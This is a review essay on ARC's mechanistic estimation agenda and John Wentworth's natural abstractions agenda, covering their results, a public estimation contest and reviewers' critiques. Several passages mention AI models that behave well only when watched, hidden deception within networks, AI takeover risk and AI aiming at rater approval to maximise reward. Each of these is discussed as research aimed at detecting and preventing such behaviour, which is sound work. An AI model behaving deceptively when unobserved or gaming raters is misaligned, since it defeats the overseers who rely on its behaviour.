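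This rule is meant for models that behave well only when watched. Mike Winer, who wrote ARC's 2026 overview, extends it to every part of a network. A mechanistic method may not treat two units as correlated because they moved together on 100 samples, or rely on samples from a complicated object it has built out of the model. ARC wants to break a model into pieces that are individually simple and can't "conspire" with each other. Examining units one at a time would not be enough, because deception would lie in how they interact.

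As a rough guide, Neyman says that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling altogether. Winer allows an estimator to choose at random which inputs it examines, as long as it assumes nothing about the rest. He also warns that readers won't have a complete sense of the concept when they finish. This vagueness matters little for the algorithms ARC has published so far, because they never run the network. It would matter more for a method that combined deduction with sampling, since ARC would have to use its own judgement to decide whether the method counted.

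### Random half-spaces and other products

The first problem ARC solved under the new standard was to find the chance that a random direction in n dimensions lies in all of k random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. If the boundaries are exactly perpendicular, the chance is 1/2ᵏ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten half-spaces. Random boundaries are only roughly perpendicular, so an accurate answer must account for all the angles between them.

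ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere and multiplies in one half-space at a time. The exact product would soon become unmanageable, so after each step the algorithm replaces it with the closest polynomial of low degree. It can then calculate the final polynomial's average exactly. More computation allows a higher degree. In 100 dimensions, for example, the computation needed for a million samples allows degree 3, because 100³ is a million. The hard part was finding each polynomial quickly enough, which ARC did by writing the polynomials in a form suited to normally distributed inputs.

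In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extended the approach to other quantities that are averages of a product of random factors. One is the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle with many clauses, each satisfied when at least one of its three conditions holds. Another is the permanent of a random table of numbers, which is like a determinant without the minus signs. ARC roughly matched or beat sampling on the half-spaces and the puzzles, ignoring logarithmic factors. It was further behind on permanents of tables of zeros and ones.

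Neyman had listed a different kind of permanent, for tables of +1 and −1, among ARC's successes in 2025. The 2026 update calls that case trivial because the terms being added are uncorrelated, so this early success was weaker evidence than it had seemed. The correction also shows that the standard worked, since ARC could tell an easy success from a hard one and moved to the harder version.

### Random networks and cumulant propagation

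The most developed result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common type of neural network. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total. This function is often ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. ARC chooses all the weights at random and tries to estimate the average output over normally distributed inputs.

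For example, a single unit's average output can be calculated without samples. Suppose the unit adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, then applies ReLU. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. The average after ReLU is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

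In later layers, the values are no longer normally distributed, and the units are correlated because they share inputs. Cumulant propagation accounts for this by summarizing each layer's distribution with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the actual distribution departs from one. At each layer, the algorithm calculates the new cumulants from the old ones, up to some maximum order K, and drops the rest. The first-order cumulant at the output is the estimate.

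Dropping the higher orders works because in a wide random network each total combines many small, weakly related contributions, and such totals are nearly normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the network. For a small enough target error ε² and a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. At a width of 256, that would make it 256 times faster before constant factors, which the theorem ignores. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

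In those experiments, Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find the right answer, then compared the methods at equal numbers of arithmetic operations. At a width of 256, the best versions of their algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spaces samples more carefully, improved sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. On actual hardware, ARC's algorithms are often slower than sampling, because nobody at ARC has seriously tried to optimise them.

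The result on rare events is closest to ARC's purpose. The researchers changed the networks so that the output was the probability that a unit's value exceeds 3, and gave each method a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples. Plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The third-order version of cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it remained more accurate than the other methods until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. ARC's earlier experiment on small language models was less encouraging, because a search for bad inputs did better than a method closer to ARC's ideas. That experiment used trained models, however, rather than untrained networks like these.

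The new standard mostly helped by exposing errors that matter in cumulant propagation, a method ARC had already described in 2022. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different units is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at a width of 256, but the variance of a single unit does not shrink with width. An approximation that works for different units is therefore far too inaccurate when the same unit appears twice. Wu and colleagues treated these repeated terms separately and tracked one extra total when K is odd. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling as the networks became wider, and the method no longer matched sampling. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the researchers say they found these details only because they had set out to beat sampling. This is good evidence that the change of goal improved ARC's research, whether or not the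 MSP is true.

As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, Fischer and colleagues had already explained in 2022 how to carry cumulants through MLPs, and had used averages and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. ARC extended the method to higher orders and proved how the errors behave.

The researchers also used their estimates for training. They taught a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, using gradient descent on a calculated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the smaller network stops being random as soon as training begins, and the accuracy guarantees apply only to random networks.

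### From random networks to trained ones

A random network has learned nothing for an explanation to describe, so the explanation π is empty in every result so far. These results show that ARC can build good estimators, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can find explanations, which the agenda also needs.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and cumulant propagation would drop these, so the explanation would have to specify which ones to keep.

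ARC's first serious attempt at this used a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. The network's output, before a last simple function, is close to a polynomial in the inputs. π, which had no role before, lists the polynomial's coefficients, and ARC believes it can learn them alongside the training. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from the coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to do this by brute force. If the layer is merely large, it needs a faster method, which ARC was still looking for in late 2025. Neyman reported substantial progress but no full solution, and said that even a full solution would cover only a fairly narrow setting. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as a key open problem.

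The AlgZoo collection, which ARC released in January 2026, shows more clearly how far ARC is from this goal. Most of ARC's work on it has been on small networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads only two numbers. ARC's researchers showed that the boundary between its two answers lies almost exactly where the numbers are equal, and they used the tiny mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. A second network, with 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%, took more effort. The researchers roughly matched sampling by using approximate symmetries in the network's weights, and they think they more or less understand it.

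The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units approximately do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They also used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. None of this produced a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC said that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a "major research breakthrough".

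The largest trained network that ARC more or less understood had 32 parameters, while its random networks with four hidden layers had more than 300,000, so size is not the main difficulty. The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied most are also recurrent, meaning they reuse the same weights for every number they read. Neyman had warned that this reuse allows much richer structure than in an MLP, even when the weights are random, and he thought solving the random recurrent case might be major progress towards the whole MSP.

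ARC's best guess is that an explanation takes the form of some type of compression. A trained network is very unusual if its weights are treated as random numbers, but it may be quite typical of a more structured kind of randomness, and π could describe that structure. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without any data from people. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its parameters. Together they describe the network very briefly, but recovering the network from them means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that π might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

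ARC's networks receive normally distributed numbers rather than real inputs, and analysing a chatbot's weights will not reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. Like Christiano, Winer would learn such facts from data. He considers this safe because natural data has not been optimised to fool anyone. In mid-2026, he wrote that ARC had spent very little time on the problem of real inputs.

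At the end of August 2026, matching sampling on tiny trained networks was still a goal. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about the AlgZoo models, Hilton (2026) recommended it as a "practical intermediate target" on the way to understanding a network completely, and said it can be surprisingly hard to reach.

### The public challenge

The new standard gives every method a score, so other people can compete on it. In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that estimates a random MLP's average outputs from its weights, within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC encouraged them to use language models too, partly to find out whether AI can make progress on ARC's problems now that there is a score to improve. ARC also said it strongly expected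 the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The warm-up round used networks 256 units wide with 8 layers. The first prize round, which opened on 18 June, raised the depth to 32 layers and the total prize money to more than $150,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The compute budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. These conditions were bad for ARC's approach. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error grows with the ratio of depth to width, which was 1 in 8 in this round, compared with 1 in 64 for the four-layer networks on which they had easily beaten sampling.

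The best methods in the first round tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed dozens of write-ups with help from a language model. The leading entries in the survey chose inputs that were spread very evenly in all directions, and saved computing by skipping units that rarely or never switched on. One team, Puffi, entered a sampling-free method whose error at the full depth was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm, but its squared error was still about eight times that of well-spaced sampling on the same networks. Puffi's stronger entry was a hybrid that used a calculation for the first nine layers to correct the sampling result, which lowered the final error by about 18%.

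For the second round, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, which returned the ratio of depth to width to 1 in 64. AIcrowd said this was to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and it seems to have helped. While the round was still open, 504aldo, a one-person team, was in about tenth place with a third-order cumulant method that used only a quarter of the budget. *Everything we tried* says that 504aldo did not expect to catch the leaders. Submissions closed on 17 October, and winners were due on 15 November.

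Changing the networks' shape is sensible if the contest is meant to improve mechanistic methods, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is most interested in those. But a win for a mechanistic method in the second round would support the MSP less than a win in the first would have, because the MSP applies to every architecture, including deep and narrow ones. The first round does not refute the MSP, since a good estimator may exist that nobody found in six weeks. Still, ARC's confident expectation has so far failed outside the wide, shallow networks where its theory already worked.

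### Christiano's two bets

Christiano's announcement of his return as executive director is undated. It alludes to the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and it was online by 25 August.

Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, in the sense of the no-coincidence principle. If simulated billiard balls collect on one side of the table, or a search algorithm works 99% of the time when you expected 1%, people have nearly always found out why, and their calculations match the experiment. Machine learning is the exception. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number from how the model works. Christiano thinks such models are more complex than other computations but not different in kind, and he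 considers the first bet very likely to succeed.

The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complicated behaviour, so perhaps a similar search could discover the explanations. ARC's director calls this bet much riskier and puts its odds at less than 50-50. The mathematical record gives only limited support, because mathematicians choose questions they have some hope of answering, while gradient descent doesn't select for behaviour that can be explained. The AlgZoo results are more direct evidence, and so far they count against the bet. Gradient descent easily produced a network with 432 parameters that ARC's researchers could not explain after substantial effort, though they worked largely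 by hand rather than with the automatic search that the bet is about.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals would require an automatic and efficient way to explain trained models, including models trained on real data, and estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi had heard figures of 10 to 20% from colleagues at ARC.

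Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This reduction is much smaller than the 10% because success would not remove all the risk, and because some of the work might get done later even without ARC's present effort. He presents these numbers as personal judgements and does not show a calculation.

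The benefit comes mainly if existing alignment methods stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20 to 30% chance. When a reader questioned this figure, he added that developers have not pushed existing methods anywhere near their limits. He therefore thinks it fairly likely that those methods could work in principle, and that a takeover, if one happened, would be the result of people applying them badly. He offered this as an argument against his own project, since better use of current methods might then do more good than a new theory.

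Christiano calls the agenda a specific and falsifiable technical bet. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which counting from August 2026 means between February and August 2027. He did not promise a verdict by then or name a result that would count as failure, although a result on the 432-parameter network would be an obvious candidate. As of 12 November 2026, ARC had published no new progress report on its blog, and the latest post on its index was still Winer's overview from mid-2026.

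## Natural abstractions: John Wentworth's yearly reports

John Wentworth's agenda depends on people being able to recognise at least some of the concepts inside an AI, whereas ARC would accept explanations that no person can follow. Wentworth expects people to be able to do this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, his bet that very different minds form many of the same concepts when they learn about the same world. If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI probably has a concept of a tree, and perhaps of a human being, that is close to ours.

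Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote a long outside review of the agenda, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, and checked their understanding with Wentworth in person. They separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the mathematical claim, sometimes confused with it, that natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system carry redundantly.

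Chan and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a spinning gear. You can work out its speed of rotation from any small patch, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. But you can't work out how one particular atom is jiggling by looking at other patches. A mind that needs to predict the gear will therefore track its speed and ignore the jiggling of individual atoms. Redundancy alone doesn't pick out concepts, though. The gear's temperature is also redundant, and so is three times its speed plus seven times its temperature, which nobody uses as a concept. The hypothesis also needs natural concepts to be roughly separate from one another, and no theorem had shown this when Chan and colleagues wrote.

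The everyday evidence for natural abstractions is good. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, add that engineers can merge separately trained networks, and cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. Chan and colleagues found the evidence on networks more mixed. In one experiment they cite, networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, still learned different representations of a mathematical task. They also note that agreement between people is weak evidence about AI because people have similar brains.

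### Why abstraction might be the bottleneck

Wentworth looks for robust bottlenecks because a problem that blocks many known plans will probably also block plans nobody has thought of yet. His example is someone in 1940 who wants to build an amplifier out of solid materials. They can't know the final design, but being able to make prototypes quickly and see the electric fields inside them will help with almost any design. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) contains his fullest argument that abstraction is such a bottleneck.

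Researchers who want to redirect an AI towards one of its own concepts first have to find the concept. They usually choose a unit to examine, such as a single neuron, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks they have picked the wrong units, whereas many of them conclude that networks are too tangled to understand. He thinks they could use a theory of abstraction to identify the right units.

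The same problem comes up when you try to define an agent. Suppose you want a program that searches a physics simulation for anything that copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies are never identical atom for atom, so the program needs a rule for which differences matter. Wentworth guesses that this is about 80% of the problem. It also comes up with human values, because people care about trees and other people, not quantum fields. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. A formal account of this wish has to connect the person's concept of the tree to the tree itself.

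Wentworth thinks handing alignment research to AI doesn't avoid the problem either. He compares it to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A better expert would not help much, because the client doesn't understand what they are asking for.

Wentworth gives ordinary methods about a 10% chance of working without any of this theory. In that scenario, AI learns human concepts by itself, and developers manage to aim it at the right ones by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they arise. He expects AI to learn the concepts, but he worries about the aiming. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so an AI earns the most reward by aiming at whatever raters will approve of, even when they are wrong.

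These examples show that a theory of abstraction would help with many plans, but not that the plans will fail without one. Chan and colleagues point out that probability theory formally rests on measure theory, yet you can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect outsiders to be convinced, because people would need to work on these problems themselves and keep running into the need for a theory of abstraction. He may be right, but this makes the argument hard for anyone else to check or refute.

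### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's best-known early result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each person gets it wrong one time in ten. After 20 people, the answer matches the original about 50.6% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. If everyone passes it on perfectly, it survives however long the line is. Wentworth concludes that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. In his example of a box of gas, the total energy is conserved and the details of the molecules' motion are lost.

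Chan and colleagues stated the theorem precisely and proved it. It concerns a chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The information Xₙ carries about X₀ can't increase as n grows or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. For each n, fₙ(Xₙ) is the smallest summary of Xₙ that keeps all of this information. The theorem is that these summaries converge, which means they almost stop changing far enough along the chain.

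The three reviewers thought Wentworth had read too much into this result, which is only about what happens in the limit. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it is irrelevant in another galaxy. Taken literally, the theorem would exclude the gear's speed, which is one of the agenda's examples of a natural abstraction.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's later work replaces the long chain with a condition on the parts of a system. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes but doesn't observe directly. They call a latent Λ natural over two parts, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

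- **Mediation.** Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, the uncertainty left about Λ after seeing either part is at most some small number ε.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 10,000 flips, and the first batch has 6,231 heads. You should expect about the same number in the second batch, give or take 70. If you then learn that the coin lands heads exactly 62% of the time, you should expect 6,200, give or take about 50, and the first batch no longer helps you predict the second. The bias therefore mediates between the batches. It is also roughly redundant, because you can estimate the bias to within about 0.005 from either batch alone.

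Variables that meet only one of the conditions are easy to find. Which side the coin favours is redundant, since you can work it out from either batch, but it doesn't mediate. Even if you know that the coin favours heads, you can still learn from the first batch whether to expect 6,000 heads or 9,000 in the second. The bias together with the results of the first ten flips does mediate, but it isn't redundant, because you can't work out those flips from the second batch.

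The bias meets the conditions only approximately, and meeting one more closely means meeting the other less closely. You can't work out the bias to ten decimal places from either batch alone. Rounding it to the nearest tenth nearly always solves that problem, but then the first batch again helps you predict the second. Most interesting natural latents are also approximate, so it matters that Wentworth and Lorell proved their theorems for the approximate case too.

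Their central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines every variable that is redundant across them. In their example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then repeats the process with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely, the two medians will disagree only about 2% of the time, so the median is close to redundant. The bias mediates between the two sets of flips and, as the theorem implies, nearly determines the median.

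In the application to alignment, two agents, Alice and Bob, could be a person and an AI. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's is. She has that guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ share, including Alice's latent. The guarantee requires a natural latent because Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from X₂ alone as well.

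This is the agenda's strongest result. It has a short proof and applies to any two agents that meet its assumptions, whatever they are made of. But the assumptions are demanding. The agents must already agree about the probabilities of the observations and about how to divide them into parts. Some systems also have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract the information from Bob's latent, only that the latent contains it. Chan and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. A one-way function scrambles a message so that the output still contains all the original information, but nobody can feasibly recover it. An AI's concepts could likewise match ours in the theorem's sense and still be unreadable. ARC has a similar worry about finished networks, so it wants to record their structure during training.

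### 2021 and 2022: theory ahead, practice behind

In *The Plan*, Wentworth intended to work out abstraction first, then prove theorems about what training and evolution tend to produce, such as one explaining why neural networks and living things are both so modular. He compared a tool for measuring abstractions to the thermometer, which let people study heat by experiment. Researchers could use such a tool to get a numerical answer to whether a network has a concept of a tree.

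He was optimistic in large part because he expected that within about five years alignment researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and tools, or at least that he would have a workable approach himself. He said he would change his strategy only if the time left until advanced AI fell to about 18 to 24 months, in which case he would put together the best solution he could from whatever he understood.

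A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he reported that theory had gone considerably faster than expected and practice slightly slower. He said this can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet. Practice had gone worse than "slightly slower" suggests. He had missed his milestone of efficient algorithms for simulated environments, and he and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life and basically failed. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. It is a fair first test for a theory of abstraction because people watching it easily pick out shapes that travel across the grid.

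Some of the theoretical progress didn't last either. In his 2022 report, Wentworth said he had found a satisfying proof that natural abstractions take a particular simple mathematical form. This was one of the year's main theoretical results, and his next step was to implement the algorithms it implied. By March 2023, he had told Chan and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the whole statement was false. He was open about the error, but anyone relying on the 2022 report would have thought the theory was in better shape than it was.

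In the 2022 report, Wentworth also gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He pointed out that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another theorist, had all arrived at roughly the same problem by early 2022, and that researchers doing experiments on the insides of networks seemed to be heading towards it too. By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach. This did not make the forecast a bad one, since he had put the chance below half. But he had counted on the change to speed up progress, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of a good outcome as well.

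### Two reviews from March 2023

Nate Soares, a researcher who had worked on the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a review less than two weeks after Chan, Lang and Jenner published theirs. He had questioned Wentworth at length. Soares liked the aim and many of Wentworth's intuitions, but thought the technical results were oversold.

Both reviews objected to theorems about infinity. Soares gave the example that if you forget everything about one window, you can still guess a lot about its width, height and tint from other windows, and perhaps this is what makes "window" a natural concept. But the theorem he studied applied only to infinitely many variables, and there are finitely many windows. Soares tried to get a finite version from Wentworth and couldn't. Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to produce one.

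He has answered this criticism better than the others. By the end of 2023 he and Lorell had developed natural latents, which work for finite systems, allow for approximation and apply to any probabilistic model.

Soares's other main objection was to a theorem that was supposed to help explain why large systems have small, useful summaries. The theorem assumes that such a summary exists, which is what Soares wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he hadn't been paying enough attention to it. Natural latents help less with this objection, because they describe what a good summary would be like, but a given system may not have one.

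Chan and colleagues also worried that the answer depends on how you divide up the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If you describe the system by the position of each particle, the description contains redundant information, because you can work out the side from either position. Physicists also use another description, which consists of the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. There you can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the redundancy disappears.

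Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. He argued that it makes little sense to mix the states of patches that are far apart. One of the reviewers answered that the centre of mass of a large group of particles does that and is still a very reasonable description. The 2025 paper on natural latents doesn't settle the argument, since it assumes that the agents can agree on how to divide the world into parts.

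The reviewers also found that Wentworth had overstated a result. He had described a claim about how small a system's summary is as "basically proven", but his theorems did not address the summary's size. He conceded that he had been a bit overexcited. This matters when reading his yearly reports because few outsiders could check the theory themselves. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody had fully formalised the Telephone Theorem until they did, about a year and a half after he published it.

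The lack of experiments worried them more. Wentworth had started developing the theory to test the hypothesis on real systems, and in April, September and December 2021 he seemed optimistic about doing so soon. By March 2023 there had been no major test. He replied that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right answer, and was not yet trying to impress other people with results. He also thought formalising an idea too early often means formalising the wrong idea. This is a reasonable way to do early research, but it gives outsiders little evidence of whether the research is working.

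One reviewer later wrote that they still stood by the criticisms but thought the review had mattered less than they had hoped, because people were discussing natural abstractions less. Wentworth was writing less about the subject and had stopped mentoring newcomers, and other kinds of safety research had attracted attention.

### 2023: the grand theorem

At the end of 2023, Wentworth divided the problem into two questions. The first is which structures in the world are natural abstractions, which natural latents are meant to answer. The second is which structures inside a trained network are its natural units, and he thought singular learning theory had the right picture for that. He hoped the two lines of work would together lead to a "grand theorem" showing that training or evolution makes certain structures inside a system match certain natural abstractions in its surroundings.

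Researchers could then build the measuring tool he had imagined in 2021. They would train a network on some environment and translate the internal structures the theorem identifies into a form people can read. From this they would learn what concepts the network has and which things in the environment those concepts stand for.

The grand theorem is a much larger target than the algorithms Wentworth had hoped to have by the middle of 2022, and he gave no date for it. The best check on progress in the 2023 report is a more modest plan to test a product on customers. He and Lorell had spent a couple of months trying to make the theory work on a network that generates images, and if they succeeded, they would probably turn it into a simple product and see what customers thought. This is a useful test because customers don't care whether the theory is elegant. Wentworth had suggested something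 similar in a grant application, according to *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a dialogue with the person who was evaluating it.

Day to day, the pair relied on a weaker kind of feedback. They talked through how the mathematics would apply to test cases, such as a solid object moving in a simulation. The simulation might represent the object as connected particles, or as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. With a good theory, they should be able to identify the same object in either representation. When an idea seemed workable, they wrote a small program to test it, which usually took only days. These checks can show that a theory is wrong, but the pair chose the cases and decided whether the theory had passed themselves.

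### 2024: the image editor

The product was an image editor, and *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) describes how it failed. Existing tools let people edit an image by changing variables inside a network. Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better than those variables did, so that users would feel they were directly changing the things in the picture. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, and expected to learn something even if it didn't work.

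After three to four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. They now consider the project a "pretty major mistake". The shortcuts are probably part of the reason they learned so little, because when every step is crude, a bad result could come from the theory or from any of the shortcuts.

In the comments, Wentworth explained that the 2022 experiment that "worked quite well" had used a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, and that it had succeeded to about the same degree as the failed editor. In 2022 he had been satisfied if he could move anything in the image in any natural way, while in 2024 he wanted to do things like move one person's head. Doing equally well on a more complex network may be some progress, but the first result was recorded as a success and the second as a failure mainly because he expected more the second time.

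The pair also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid flow. Today's simulators often depend on a person to decide which large-scale quantities to track. A program that found these quantities itself could make existing simulators obsolete, which would be a very clear success for the theory. The project had produced nothing notable by the end of the year.

Wentworth also defended working on images, and called it a mistake that most researchers at the time were studying language models. He wants to see how concepts arise from raw data, and words are already the result of human abstraction. If a network links "human" and "dog" in text, it is hard to say what this shows about actual humans and dogs, whereas a link in photographs may show where dogs tend to stand. Several readers disagreed because they thought images were messy and text maps more easily onto the concepts people use.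 Images do seem better for studying where concepts come from. But much of the concern about AI is about systems that reason and act through language, so researchers would still need to show that a success with images carries over to those systems.

Wentworth now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. Earlier in the year, he and Lorell had estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this was difficult but plausible, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive and good feedback from a practical application might bring a similar gain. He doesn't explain how he measured any of this.

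Taken literally, the estimate means they were working at a quarter to a third of the necessary speed, two years after Wentworth had judged he was on pace. The two judgements aren't directly comparable, because in 2022 he expected much more help from the rest of the field. But the improvement they hoped for depended partly on a working application, and their main attempt to build one had just failed.

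Wentworth's forecast for AI had split into two scenarios. He thought people were probably too excited about OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. If so, AI that could improve itself without human help was about ten years away, and another AI winter, a period of falling interest and investment, was likely to begin within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, such AI was two to three years away. The AI industry kept growing rapidly through 2025 and most of 2026, which counts against the slower scenario. The faster scenario has self-improving AI arriving between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Wentworth had said he would change strategy once such AI was 18 to 24 months away, and the faster forecast was only just beyond that when he made it.

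### 2025: looking for the next foothold

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold on the problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. By the end of 2025, he and Lorell had moved their main effort from natural latents to looking for the next foothold, a search he calls "wide open, very exploratory".

He says natural latents help identify the information that matters far away but give little guidance on how to represent it. They may show which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the voltages and currents in a circuit, but not the law itself. They also don't let you generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary. The pair understand even less about how networks store patterns. Ideally, they would learn how a network represents the world without first knowing what it represents, then look inside trained networks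 to discover which abstractions are natural. They have several tools that may help, including singular learning theory, but none directly answers the central question.

This list is the most useful part of the report for outsiders, because they could tell if someone solved one of the problems on it. But it gives no dates, and some of the problems are old. In March 2023, Chan and colleagues complained that the theory ignored how minds represent abstractions. Wentworth agreed, and said that this problem had been his main work for the past month and probably would be in the near future. The problem was still unsolved almost three years later.

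The reader who told Wentworth that he wasn't moving fast enough was comparing his progress with the estimate that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive. This reader thought the work was going wrong because it jumped from a few examples straight to the most general laws, a mistake for which the seventeenth-century philosopher Francis Bacon criticised followers of Aristotle. In the reader's opinion, the work on natural latents treats a particular tree and the category "tree" as the same kind of thing, and it would be better to study many individual words closely and generalise slowly. Another reader doubted that there is a single formula for good concepts, any more than there is one for a strong economy.

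Wentworth's report contains a partial answer. He says that natural latents can sometimes identify particular clusters or divide an object into its parts, such as a circuit into wires and transistors. That makes the theory less crude than the first reader suggests, but it doesn't show that the theory can handle the variety of ordinary human concepts. The readers were right to ask for evidence of that.

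The same reader raised a more serious problem for alignment. Concepts like love and humour may depend on how human minds are built. If so, the hypothesis could be true for gases, gears and trees but false for the things people most want an AI to care about. Wentworth has allowed for this to some extent since 2022, when he decided to find out by experiment which targets an AI can represent. One such target is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He thinks corrigibility might be a simpler concept than human values, though he isn't sure it is a single concept.

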